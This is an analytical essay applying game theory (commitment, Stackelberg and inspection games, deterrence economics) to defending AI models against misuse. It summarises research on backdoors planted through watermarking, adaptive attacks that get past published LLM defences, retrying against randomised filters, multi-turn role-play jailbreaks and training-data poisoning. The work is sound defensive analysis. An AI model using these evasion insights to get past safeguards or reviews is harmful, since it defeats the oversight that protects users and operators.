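Which side has the advantage may also depend on what the system has to learn. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves that for every learnable classification task, at least one of three things exists. Let S be the amount of computation sufficient to learn the task with a small error rate ε.

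| What exists | What it achieves | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The trainer plants hidden errors in a model, and whoever receives it can neither correct them nor recognise the inputs that trigger them | The trainer uses S, the recipient less than about √S |
| Adversarial defence | The defender answers nearly all the attacker's inputs correctly or detects the attack, without raising alarms on ordinary data | The defender uses about S, the attacker less than about √S |
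| Transferable attack | The attacker sends inputs that look ordinary but cause too many errors in every defender's model | Both use S |

A watermark of this kind lets a company prove that somebody has copied its model. A dishonest supplier could use the same technique as a backdoor. The transferable attack is nearly a universal attack because it works against every defender with the stated amount of computation, including those that train their own models.

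To prove the theorem, Głuch and colleagues set up a zero-sum game between a trainer who plants a watermark and a recipient who tries to remove it. Each strategy is a circuit of limited size, where a circuit is a program built from simple logical operations. There are finitely many such circuits, so the minimax theorem guarantees that the game has a value. If the recipient does well in equilibrium, a defender can use the recipient's strategy to protect its own classifier. The defender raises an alarm if the strategy detects a test, or if the strategy's answers often differ from the classifier's. If the trainer does well, and somebody who learned the task independently could answer her inputs correctly, she has a watermark, because only recipients of her model fail. If nobody could do so within the limit on computation, her inputs fool everyone under that limit, and she has a transferable attack.

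The defence works only against an attacker with much less computation than the defender, roughly the square root. Głuch and colleagues' rule of thumb is that against an attacker who can use T operations, the defender should use about T², if a defence exists at all. An attacker with a million operations would call for a defender with about a trillion. The defence also doesn't have to raise an alarm until the error rate exceeds seven times its ordinary level, so a classifier that is normally wrong 1% of the time could be wrong on 7% of the attacker's inputs. The theorem guarantees one of the three only for some proportion of input sizes.

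Głuch and colleagues also construct a task with a transferable attack. The classifier must determine on which side of an unknown line a point on a circle lies, and half the points are encrypted in a way that allows computation on them without decrypting them. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, picks a point very close to it and sends it encrypted. The defender can't tell that the point is hard, so it can't reject it as suspicious and often gets the answer wrong. The attacker needs about 1/ε computation, and the attack works even against defenders with about 1/ε². However, the main theorem doesn't cover this kind of task, because each encrypted question has many valid answers.

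Głuch and colleagues prove that any task with a transferable attack yields a basic cryptographic tool, namely two sources of data that differ greatly but that no efficient program can tell apart. Encryption is therefore more than a convenient choice here. For tasks with simple enough rules, they prove that a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computation. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the possible rules can label in every combination of ways. Straight lines through the centre of a circle have a VC dimension of 2, while large neural networks can represent far more complicated rules. The theorem also assumes a yes-or-no label and a single correct answer for each input, so it does not yet cover a chatbot, which can answer the same prompt well in many ways.

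## Commitment: what the defender gains or loses by moving first

In the two-route game and the game with numbered attacks, the player who moves last has the advantage because he knows what he has to beat. Schelling studied the opposite case, in which a player does better by moving first and giving up the chance to change his mind. An AI company can gain by committing to some parts of its defence in advance and lose by committing to others.

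### How a player gains by giving up options

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, he won't believe that $16,000 is the limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000 in total, so he would walk away, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets a lower price because the bet has made his other options worse.

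This works only if the seller sees the bet and believes that a court would enforce it. It fails if the seller can undo the bet, for instance by paying the third person a small sum to release the buyer. The buyer also has to commit first. If the seller has already bound himself to $19,000 in the same way, neither can give in and the sale falls through.

Schelling found no simple, universal way to make commitments. A player can send an agent with instructions that the agent can't change, or publicly stake his reputation so that backing down would be worse for him than standing firm. An AI company could sign a contract with an outside firm to review a fixed share of sessions, but the contract would bind the company only as long as the two could not quietly cancel it.

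A commitment in the narrow sense fixes what a player will do regardless of what the other side does, and has the same effect as moving first. A threat fixes how the player will react to the other side's move. Schelling uses "threat" only for reactions the player would rather not carry out when the time comes, and calls the others warnings. An operator that says it will ban people for misuse is usually giving a warning, because it is better off without those users. The company that announced it would shut down its whole service after any attack made an empty threat, because nothing bound it to follow through.

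A promise also binds a player to something he may later prefer not to do, but for the other side's benefit. For example, a company might promise not to sue people who report flaws in its model. They are more likely to believe the promise if they can sue the company for breaking it, which is why Schelling treats a corporation's "right" to be sued as an advantage.

Some threats would harm the person making them so much that nobody believes they would be carried out. A driver whose passenger pulls a gun can't credibly threaten to crash the car on purpose, but he can floor the accelerator until the passenger throws the gun out of the window. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance, because the driver chooses to run the risk but doesn't fully control whether the car crashes. Threats between states often work this way. Random reviews are different, because the operator can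 afford every review and decides how often to make one.

Schelling mainly asks whether and how a player can bind himself. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player, the leader, is assumed to have this ability, and the problem is what he should commit to. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, requires that the leader be unable to go back on the commitment and that the follower see it before he moves. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower plays his best response to the commitment, and the leader chooses the commitment that is best for him given that response.

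### The inspection game with commitment

Without commitment, the operator in the inspection game reviews half the sessions, the attacker attempts misuse in 10% of them, and the operator loses 1 on average. Now suppose the operator can commit to a review rate q that the attacker sees, although he still can't tell which sessions it will review. He gets 4 − 8q from an attempt and 0 from staying out. The operator can find its best rate by considering each of his two replies separately:

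- He attempts misuse if q is at most 0.5. The operator then gets −q − 10(1 − q) = 9q − 10, which is at most −5.5.
- He stays out if q is at least 0.5. The operator then gets −q, which is at most −0.5.

The operator should therefore review just over half the sessions. At exactly half, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and staying out, so reviewing slightly more makes staying out the better choice for him.

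| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions reviewed | 50% | Just over 50% |
| Sessions with attempted misuse | 10% | 0% |
| Operator's loss from reviewing | 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Operator's loss from missed misuse | 0.5 | 0 |
| Operator's total loss | 1 | About 0.5 |

The review rate barely changes, but the operator gains because the attacker now stays out. The attacker's average payoff is 0 either way, so the operator gains without the attacker losing, which couldn't happen in a zero-sum game.

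Schelling worked through a similar example in which a player commits to making a punishing move with some probability. That player should also set the probability just above the level that changes the other side's choice, because he doesn't want to make the move more often than he must.

Without commitment, the attacker would not stay out for long, because the operator would stop reviewing. A committed operator has to keep paying for reviews in which it expects to find nothing, and its managers would see that they could save money by cutting them. An announcement alone is therefore not enough. The attacker also has to learn the true review rate, and successful deterrence makes this harder, since an operator that has deterred every attacker has no bans to show as evidence. Schelling advises tying agreements about things nobody can observe to something people can observe. An outside auditor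 could do this by staging fake misuse attempts and publishing the share that the operator caught.

Commitment also makes harsher punishment useful to the operator. If the attacker's loss when caught rises from 4 to 12, reviewing just over a quarter of sessions deters him, and the operator's loss falls to about 0.25. Without commitment, the same change left the operator's loss at 1. But if the attacker loses nothing when caught, the operator has to review every session to deter him, and it gains nothing from committing.

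### Committing to a mixed strategy

Committing to a mixed strategy is different from choosing a pure strategy at random and committing to it. Suppose the operator tossed a coin once and announced that it would review either every session or none. The attacker would stay out after the first announcement and attack after the second, so the operator would lose (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 on average. If the operator instead announced the odds and made a separate draw for each session, it would lose only about 0.5, because the attacker would know the odds but not the result.

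In Conitzer's main example, the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up always gives the leader 1 more than Down, so in the Nash equilibrium without commitment he plays Up, the follower plays Left, and each gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to play Down with probability 51% and Up otherwise, because the follower still prefers Right and the leader gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

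Many game theorists would call this an ordinary sequential game whose first move is the choice of a probability. Conitzer agrees but argues that mixed commitments deserve study in their own right. The game tree has infinitely many branches, one for each probability, so a computer can't store it. An analyst can instead work from the table, finding the best commitment that leads the follower to choose each reply and then comparing the results, as in the inspection game above. This takes one linear program per reply and is fast even for large tables, whereas nobody knows a fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game.

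Being able to commit to a mixed strategy never hurts the leader if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, because the leader can always commit to his Nash strategy and do at least as well as in the Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, he also gains nothing from committing, by the minimax theorem. Having to commit to a pure strategy can hurt him, as it does in the two-route game.

### When the defender need not know whether it is watched

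A company often can't tell whether attackers have studied its defence. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) examine when this uncertainty matters in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. In a security game, a defender assigns guards to some of several targets, and an attacker chooses one target to attack. Guarding the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but their payoffs need not be exact opposites. Police at Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals were already using software based on Stackelberg versions of such games.

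Korzhyk and colleagues proved that every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also part of a Nash equilibrium if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. The defender can then play its Stackelberg strategy whether or not the attacker is watching. It doesn't matter which Nash equilibrium the attacker has in mind, because any equilibrium strategy of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

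The condition on guards is necessary. In one example, a single guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together, and the attacker never wants 3 or 4. The defender gets at least 9 if the attacker strikes target 1, but at most −2 if he strikes target 2. A defender that can commit guards 1 and 2 only half the time and gets 9.5, because guarding them more would drive the attacker from target 1 to target 2. An attacker who can't see the defence expects the guard always to cover 1 and 2, since there is no point in guarding targets that nobody wants. He therefore strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the guard could cover target 2 alone, the defender would not have to choose between the two strategies. Air marshals face such a restriction, because they have to fly back as well as out.

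A software company can usually switch on part of a defence without the rest, so this condition may not be very restrictive. The assumption that the attacker strikes only one target is less realistic, since someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards can use it for many kinds of misuse. Korzhyk and colleagues found that when an attacker can strike several targets at once, the Stackelberg strategy is not a Nash strategy in a relatively large number of games.

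The inspection game is not a security game in this sense, because the operator incurs a loss for each review and the attacker can choose not to attack. Reviewing just over half the sessions is still a good choice whether or not the attacker sees the review rate. The operator loses about 0.5 if he sees it. If he doesn't and attempts misuse 10% of the time, the operator loses 1, the least it can lose against that strategy.

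### A released model is a first move

A company that releases a model has to move first. Anyone can send the model prompts, see how it answers and adapt the next prompt. If the company publishes the weights, attackers can also study the network itself, and the company can't recall the copies. Releasing a model commits the company to one network, which is closer to always guarding the same route than to publishing the probability of guarding each route. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study of published defences for language models, found that attackers who adapted to each defence could get past most of them.

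The order of moves also explains why a defence can look strong when its inventors publish it. If they test it against attacks that already existed when they designed it, they are moving second. Once they publish, attackers can move after them.

Randomising at the moment of use, for example by choosing among several filters afresh for every prompt, seems to restore the defender's advantage, since attackers can't know the draw. But an attacker who can try again doesn't need to know it. If each try succeeds independently with probability s, at least one of n tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s = 2%, this gives:

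| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

The defender would have to cut the success rate per try nearly fortyfold, to about 0.05%, to hold the chance of at least one success in 200 tries to 10%. A company that cares about an attacker's first success should calculate the payoffs for a whole campaign of tries.

The calculation also assumes that each attempt gets an independent random draw. A system could instead make one secret draw per account and treat similar prompts from that account alike. Retrying the same prompt would then be useless, and the attacker would need new accounts or substantially different prompts.

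### Limits, bans, secrecy and updates

A limit of ten tries a day spreads 200 tries over 20 days but doesn't make any of them less likely to succeed. It helps only if something happens in the meantime, such as the operator noticing the attack or repairing the flaw.

Bans reduce the number of tries. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 2%, and the operator recognises each failed try as an attack with probability 10% and closes the account. The attacker then succeeds before he is banned with probability

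0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 17%.

If the operator recognises half the failures, the attacker's chance of success with one account falls to about 4%. But an attacker who can open new accounts then needs only about 25 of them per success, and only about six at the lower recognition rate. Bans therefore work only to the extent that the operator can stop attackers from opening new accounts.

Schelling's advice on threats also applies to bans. He recommends tying a penalty to something visible and clearly defined, such as carrying a weapon rather than intending to use it, because a vague limit leaves the threatener room to back down. An operator could tie suspensions to repeated variations of a prompt that it has already refused. He also recommends dividing a large threat into small steps, each mild enough that the threatener would be willing to carry it out. The company that threatened to shut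 down its whole service could instead restrict one feature after each attack, and attackers would have less reason to doubt that threat. Automatic penalties have a drawback, which Schelling illustrates with a watchdog that may also bite people who are not trespassing. A system that suspends accounts more readily will likewise suspend more innocent users.

Under the Stackelberg model, a defender should publish its probabilities, even though secrecy is the obvious response to an attacker who learns by watching. Guo, An and colleagues point out in *Strategic Information Revelation and Commitment in Security Games* that real security forces combine uniformed officers with plainclothes ones. Their explanation is that a public commitment also reveals how many guards the defender has.

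In one example, a police station must protect two districts, A and B, with one patrol unit on half its days and two on the others. An attacker gains 8 from striking A when it is unguarded and loses 4 when it is guarded. For B, the attacker gains 6 or loses 2. The game is zero-sum. If the police reveal their strength and commit, they get −2 on one-unit days and 2 on two-unit days. If they hide the second unit, the attacker can't tell the two kinds of day apart, and the police still get −2 on one-unit days but get 2.8 on two-unit days.

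Guo and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum game of this kind, hiding resources strategically does at least as well as public commitment. When the game isn't zero-sum, commitment can do better. In a second version of the example, a successful attack on A costs the police only 4. Secrecy then gives the police −1 and 3. Guo and colleagues report 0 and 4 for commitment, but the 4 is a mistake, because an attacker who knows that both districts are fully guarded prefers B, where the police get 2. The police could get about 2.7 by leaving A unguarded one time in six, which is just enough to make the attacker willing to strike A. Commitment would still beat secrecy on average, by about 1.3 to 1.

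The operator in the inspection game gains from commitment only if the attacker knows the review rate, since he can't respond to a rate he doesn't know. Schelling similarly argues that a player can stake his reputation only if the public can see both what he promised and what he did. But the operator must keep secret which sessions it will review, or the attacker would wait for one without a review. It also has good reason to hide how its reviewers recognise misuse, because the attacker could use that knowledge to disguise his attempts.

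A company that can update its AI system can respond after it has seen an attack. This helps when it needs to repair a flaw or replace a filter that attackers have learned to evade. But the freedom to make changes is a weakness when it lets the company cut its review rate as soon as attacks stop, and Schelling warns that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". A company would do well to commit to a review rate while staying free to change its methods. If it publishes the model's weights, it can do neither for the copies, because people can run them without its reviews or updates.

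### Han and Zhu's leader-follower model

In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu (2025) treat a conversation with a language model as a series of leader-follower rounds. In each round, the model replies, and the attacker reads the reply before writing the next prompt. If the attacker eventually gets a forbidden answer, the attacker receives 1 and the defender receives −1. If the conversation ends safely or the defender blocks it, both receive 0.

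One of their examples shows why the defender should think several moves ahead. When an attacker uses role-play to make a dangerous request, the model can refuse outright or steer the conversation towards something safer. Steering looks just as safe at first, but the attacker can build on the reply and get the answer one turn later.

The defender leads in this game only in the sense that it can't take back a reply. It doesn't commit to a policy that the attacker can study beforehand. Committing to a mixed strategy wouldn't help it anyway, because the two players' payoffs are exact opposites. Since blocking carries no penalty, a model that refuses every prompt already plays optimally. Self-RedTeam's original proof has the same weakness.

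Nobody can solve the game over all possible prompts, so Han and Zhu define a local equilibrium condition. Let v be 1 if the attacker has got a forbidden answer at the current point of the conversation, and 0 if he hasn't. Let v̄ be the average success of prompts near the current one. The conversation is in a local ε-equilibrium if

v = 0 and v̄ ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. A true equilibrium condition would limit the attacker's gain from his best deviation, but this one limits only the average gain. Suppose 1% of the nearby prompts work and ε is 0.02. The condition holds, yet an attacker who tries 200 nearby prompts at random has an 87% chance of finding one that works. The condition also places no limit on what he can achieve by starting a quite different conversation.

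Han and Zhu's defence stores attack prompts that have worked, simulates follow-ups to find others that would work, and blocks new prompts that closely resemble any of these. They tested it on four models against an attacker who used earlier results to guide his search. The table shows the average number of successful attacks in 100 rounds.

| Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
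| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 |

In 200 rounds against DeepSeek-V3, successful attacks fell from 79.0 to 39.4. The attacker still succeeded about once every five rounds, instead of once every two or three, so Han and Zhu overstate the result when they claim that the defence effectively neutralises adaptive attackers. The experiment also didn't measure how often the defence would block innocent users, because the prompts came from a simulated attacker, yet Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that it doesn't interfere with ordinary use.

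Moving first also contributes little to the improvement. The defence collects dangerous prompts, including some the attacker has already used, and blocks anything similar. The defender gains by updating after the attacker has moved.

### When the attacker moves first

An attacker who poisons training data has to move first. He must plant his examples before the developer trains the model, and he can't adapt them once the developer has collected the data. If they fail, he may have to wait months for the next training run.

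Moving second could give the developer a large advantage: in the two-route game, seeing the attacker's route before choosing a defence would cut its expected loss from 0.75 to 0. But this works only if the developer can recognise the poison. It holds all the data, yet a few harmful examples among millions may look like the rest. Suppose it discovers the attacker's route with probability d, whichever route that is, and otherwise learns nothing. Its expected loss is then 0.75(1 − d), or 0.45 if d is 40%. If Vassilev is right about how little poison is enough, d may be close to zero. The two sides are then in effect moving simultaneously, even though the developer acts months after the attacker.

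The developer can also give up its advantage by being predictable. If it always cleans its data with the same published method, the attacker can test his examples against that method before he plants them, so the developer has in effect moved first. It can avoid this by keeping some of its checks secret or by choosing them only after it has collected the data.

A threat must come before the poisoning to deter it. Schelling observes that the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act before anyone makes the threat, because then nothing is left to deter. If a developer collects its data before announcing that it will trace and sue poisoners, it can deter only those who were planning to poison the next dataset.

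## How much defence it takes to deter an attacker

In the inspection game, an attacker who loses nothing when caught will keep trying unless the operator reviews every session. But most attacks cost something to prepare, so even one with a good chance of success may not be worth attempting. If an attack costs $600 to prepare and has a 50% chance of bringing in $1,000, the attacker loses $100 on average. A defender can deter attackers it cannot identify or punish if it makes their successes rare or brief enough.

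### A race to find a flaw

Majumdar and Chavan's theorem about closing every hole establishes when testing eventually works, but not how much testing is worth doing. They address that question with a Stackelberg game about a single flaw that neither side has found yet. The defender moves first and chooses two rates. The discovery rate m is how fast its testers find the flaw, so with m = 2 they need half a unit of time on average. The repair rate u is how fast the defender ends a compromise once an attacker has started using the flaw. The attacker sees both rates and chooses a search effort a.

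1. The attacker finds the flaw at rate ra, where r is his productivity. Both waiting times are exponential, meaning that the chance of finding the flaw in the next moment doesn't depend on how long the search has lasted. He therefore finds it first with probability ra/(ra + m).
2. A compromise lasts 1/u on average and brings him v per unit of time, so it is worth v/u to him.
3. He pays c per unit of effort in advance. His expected payoff is (v/u) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.
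4. The gain from a little more effort is vrm/(u(ra + m)²) per unit. It is largest at a = 0, where it equals vr/(um), and falls as he searches harder.
5. If even that first bit of effort brings in no more than c, no amount of effort pays. He stays out exactly when mu ≥ vr/c.

Let θ stand for the threshold vr/c. Majumdar and Chavan's theorem as printed requires mu to exceed θ to deter the attacker, but their proof shows that equality is enough. When mu is below θ, the attacker's best effort is (√(θm/u) − m)/r, and he wins the race with probability 1 − √(mu/θ).

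Suppose v = 8, r = 1 and c = 2, so that θ = 4, and keep the repair rate at 1.

| Discovery rate m | Attacker's effort | Probability of compromise | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

When the defender raises m from 0.25 to 1, the attacker works harder, because he faces more competition for a prize that is still worth having. His effort peaks when m is a quarter of the discovery rate that would deter him. A security team that counted attempts would conclude that its defence had got worse, although compromises had become less likely. Two rows of the table show the same effort of 0.75, but success is three times as likely in one as in the other. Faster repair doesn't increase the attacker's effort, because it only makes the prize smaller.

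The threshold applies to the product of the two rates, so a defender can reach it by raising either one or both. With θ = 4, m = u = 2 is enough. If attacks become ten times cheaper, θ rises to 40, and the defender must raise both rates about 3.2-fold, to 6.3, or one of them tenfold. If the defender changes neither rate, the probability of compromise rises from 0 to 68%.

### When deterrence costs too much

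A defender who can deter an attacker may still prefer not to. Let L be the defender's loss per unit of time that a compromise lasts, and k the price of raising m by one. In the example, suppose that L = 8, both rates start at 1, and the defender can raise only m. The expected loss is then 8(1 − √(m/4)) = 8 − 4√m, so each further unit of m saves about 2/√m. That saving falls from 2 at the start to 1 at m = 4, where the attacker gives up and more testing saves nothing. The best choice depends on how k compares with 1 and 2.

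| Price k | Best discovery rate | Probability of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1 (buy nothing) | 50% |
| Between 1 and 2 | 4/k² | 1 − 1/k |
| 1 or less | 4 (deter) | 0% |

At a price of 1.5, the defender should raise m to about 1.8 and accept being compromised one time in three. Its spending and expected losses then total 3.83, compared with 4 if it buys nothing and 4.5 if it buys full deterrence.

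In general, deterrence through discovery is worthwhile when k ≤ Lc/(2vr). If the attacker's cost falls, deterrence requires more testing, and the highest price at which it is worthwhile also falls. The rule counts only the defender's own loss. If a company bears half the harm from misuse of its model, and users or strangers bear the rest, the most it will pay per unit of discovery is half what it would pay if it bore all the harm.

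Majumdar and Chavan find five possible outcomes when the defender can also buy faster repair: the defender buys nothing, only discovery, only repair, some of both without deterring the attacker, or enough to deter the attacker. Suppose discovery still costs 1.5 per unit and repair costs 2. The defender then buys a little discovery and much more repair (m = 1.09, u = 1.63). The attacker still gets in one time in three, but the expected time under compromise falls from 0.33 to 0.20.

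They also varied the attacker's cost c and compared a defender who can buy both discovery and repair with one whose repair rate stays at 1. In these runs, the discovery price is 0.6, the repair price is 1.2, v is 4 and L is still 8.

| Attacker's cost c | Compromise time, repair fixed | Compromise time, both for sale | Defender's total cost, repair fixed | Defender's total cost, both for sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
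| 0.125 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 6.57 | 4.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 5.73 | 3.71 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 3.40 | 2.58 |

When attacks take very few resources, the defender's best strategy no longer includes deterrence. In the top row, the defender with both options spends nothing extra on discovery, lets the attacker in about 73% of the time, and relies on removing him quickly. This suits a company mainly worried about a leaked tool or a hijacked account. Fast repair is worth little when the attacker gets an answer to a dangerous question, because one answer can do all its damage at once.

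Majumdar and Chavan state that their parameters are illustrative. Their simulation of the race closely matches their formulas, but it draws its waiting times from the distributions that the formulas assume. It therefore checks the algebra and provides no evidence about real attackers.

### Spending with and without an attacker who responds

The economics of security spending began with a model that had no strategic attacker. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) consider a firm that can spend money to make a breach less likely, with each further dollar helping less than the last, while the probability of an attack stays fixed. For two broad families of functions relating spending to risk, they prove that the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect if it spent nothing. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a review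 of the model, reports that mathematicians later extended the rule to many more functions and that others found cases where it fails.

*Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) adds an attacker who sees the defence and decides how many times to try. Each try succeeds independently with the same probability, as in the earlier calculation of 200 tries at 2% each. A first try is worth making roughly when its chance of success times the prize exceeds its cost, so at 2% the prize must be worth more than about 50 times that cost.

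The right security budget can depend heavily on how the attacker responds. For example, one of Gordon and Loeb's functions can describe a system where an attack works half the time if there is no defence, and each $10,000 spent on security halves that chance. If a breach would cost the firm $100,000 and it expects exactly one attack, it should spend about $17,900, which leaves a 14% chance of a breach.

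If the attacker can try as often as he likes, at $10,000 a try for a prize of $100,000, and each try has that 14% chance of working, he makes about three tries and succeeds with a probability of about 36%. The firm's spending and expected loss then total roughly $54,000. If the firm had spent $23,900, each try would have had less than a 9.5% chance of working and he would have stayed away. Spending that extra $6,000 would have lowered the firm's total by about $30,000. Ebel and Mitra call the amount needed to keep the attacker away the "price of deterrence". As in Majumdar and Chavan's game, the attacker's effort first rises and then falls as the defender spends more.

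In Ebel and Mitra's model, the defender should either go "all in" and deter the attacker, spend some smaller amount, or spend nothing, and a small change in circumstances can change which is best. If the system in the example above starts out more vulnerable, the cost of deterrence rises, reaching about $94,000 when an attack on the undefended system would succeed just under 80% of the time. Just above that point, the firm does better to spend nothing and accept the loss. A manager who estimated the starting risk at 78% instead of 82% would therefore budget for deterrence instead of spending nothing. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the best level of spending changes gradually because they assume different returns to spending. Neither paper measures those returns for a real system.

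All these models compare averages. Gordon and Loeb say that their model is not meant for losses that could be catastrophic, where a decision-maker would pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk. The same caution applies to the other two papers when a company is worried about mass-casualty misuse of its model, especially where they recommend less defence than it would take to deter an attacker.

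### Whether to defend a classifier

For a classifier, the price of defence is often accuracy. Samsinger and colleagues, whose defender chooses between an ordinary network and a hardened one, give the attacker a simple choice of attacking or not. Let g be his gain from a success, f his loss from a failure and o the cost of altering one picture. He attacks when the share of attacks that succeed is greater than

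(o + f)/(g + f).

If a failure costs the attacker nothing beyond the attempt itself, he breaks even at a success rate of o/g, where o is what he spends per attempt and g is what he gains from a success. An attacker who spends one cent per picture and gains ten cents from a success attacks whenever more than 10% of his pictures get through.

Hardening can influence the attacker's decision only if this ratio lies between the success rates of attacks on the two networks. If the hardened network still misreads half the attacked pictures, hardening can deter him only if each attack costs him at least half his gain per picture. The mixed equilibrium requires the same condition, and the attacker must also control a large enough share of the pictures to make hardening worthwhile for the defender. Attacks probably cost too little to meet the first condition, so he attacks every picture he can. Samsinger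 and colleagues also consider the mixed equilibrium very unstable, since a small change in one side's probabilities makes the other side switch to a pure strategy. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, by contrast, the attacker adjusts his effort by degrees because each further unit of effort brings him less.

If the attacker always attacks, hardening is worthwhile only when the attacker controls more than the break-even share of pictures. That share was about 17% for the network discussed earlier, with all mistakes counted equally. For another group of networks that Samsinger and colleagues examined, the ordinary network is best below about 10%, a moderately hardened one between about 10% and 30%, and a different hardened version above that.

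Researchers think the real share of pictures that are attacked could be as low as 1%. If 100 of 10,000 pictures were attacked, hardening the network behind the 17% figure would cause about 780 more mistakes on clean pictures and prevent about 40 on attacked ones. So the company should leave the network undefended, even though an attack is certain.

This conclusion depends heavily on treating all mistakes alike. With the same figures, hardening becomes worthwhile once a mistake caused by an attacker is about 20 times as harmful as an ordinary one. A photo-sorting service is probably well below that ratio. A system that screens luggage for weapons could easily be above it, because the attacker chooses which mistakes to cause.

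### What automation does to the cost of attack

Automated attackers can raise the threshold θ = vr/c by lowering the cost of effort c and raising the productivity r. If c falls to a tenth and r rises tenfold, θ rises a hundredfold and the defender must raise each of its rates tenfold.

*Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?* (Li and Liao, 2025) simulates one ransomware gang and many targets, all using AI that improves from round to round. An attack on a target succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the attacker's AI level divided by the target's. The gang attacks only where it expects a profit, based on its past success and payment rates. In most runs, the gang ended up with more advanced AI than its targets and kept getting richer. Li and Liao conclude that attackers may keep a financial incentive however advanced the defence.

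This follows fairly directly from the formula, which gives the attacker a 63% chance of success when the two sides are equal and a 9.5% chance when the defender's AI is ten times as advanced. If the data are worth $100,000 to the victim and half the victims pay, an attack on the stronger defender is still profitable at any cost below about $4,800. Li and Liao also set the marginal cost of AI to zero once the game has started, so they assume much of the fall in Majumdar and Chavan's c whose effects we would like to know.

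Li and Liao suggest that the gang gains an advantage because it learns from every target, while each target learns only from attacks on itself. A company that runs one model for millions of users is better placed than a ransomware victim because it can see attacks on all its accounts and repair the model for everyone at once.

Defenders can automate as well. Suppose discovery and repair each cost 1 per unit, both rates start at 1, and θ is 4. The cheapest deterrent defence is m = u = 2, at an extra cost of 2. Here is what happens when search becomes ten times cheaper:

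| Who benefits | Cheapest deterrent rates | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | m = 2, u = 2 | 2 |
| Attacker only | m = 6.3, u = 6.3 | 10.6 |
| Both sides | m = 20, u = 2 | 2.9 |

If automation cuts both sides' costs to a tenth, the defender buys ten times as much discovery, and deterrence costs only slightly more than before. Deterrence therefore depends on the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. Majumdar and Chavan's cost figures are invented and Li and Liao's come from a simulation, so neither paper establishes how far automation has changed that ratio. Finding out would require measuring what a successful attack costs with and without automation, and what it costs testers to find the same flaw first.

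### How the threshold changes with the premises

The defender needs to know vr/c but can only guess at the attacker's side of the game. If it guesses too low, the risk of compromise rises gradually. A defender who chooses m = u = 2 because it believes θ is 4 will be compromised 18% of the time if θ is really 6, and half the time if it is 16. The attacker must also know the defender's rates, since a strong defence won't deter him if he thinks it is weak. Ebel and Mitra point out that each side could benefit from spreading false estimates of its gains or losses.

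The assumption of a single flaw favours the defender. Suppose there are n flaws, the attacker searches for all of them at once, and testers find each of them at rate m. The attacker's first unit of effort is then worth n times as much, and the threshold becomes n times vr/c. With 100 flaws, the defender needs ten times the discovery rate and ten times the repair rate. If the testers must divide their time among the flaws, the defender needs even more.

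Majumdar and Chavan also treat automated testing and human red teams (people hired to attack the system) as interchangeable, so the defender buys whichever finds more flaws per dollar. Elsewhere in the paper, they note that each method has its own blind spots. A defender who bought only the cheaper kind could reach the threshold for some flaws and leave others almost untested.

The timing of the attacker's payment matters most. Majumdar and Chavan have him pay for all his effort in advance, so if the testers win the race he has wasted the money. Suppose he instead pays c per unit of effort for as long as the race lasts, and stops when someone finds the flaw. The race lasts 1/(ra + m) on average, and his expected payoff becomes

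a(vr/u − c)/(ra + m).

Whether this is positive does not depend on m. The attacker stays out if u is at least vr/c, and otherwise searches as hard as he can. More testing still makes him less likely to win if something limits his effort, but it doesn't deter him, because losing early does him little harm. In the example, the defender would need a repair rate of 4 however much it spent on testing.

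An attacker who trains his own attack model pays mostly in advance, while one who rents computing power by the hour is closer to paying as he goes. Automation could therefore weaken testing as a deterrent even if the total price of an attack stayed the same. The calculation assumes that the attacker notices when the defender has repaired the flaw. If the defender repairs it quietly, the attacker keeps paying for a search that can't succeed, which restores some of the deterrent.

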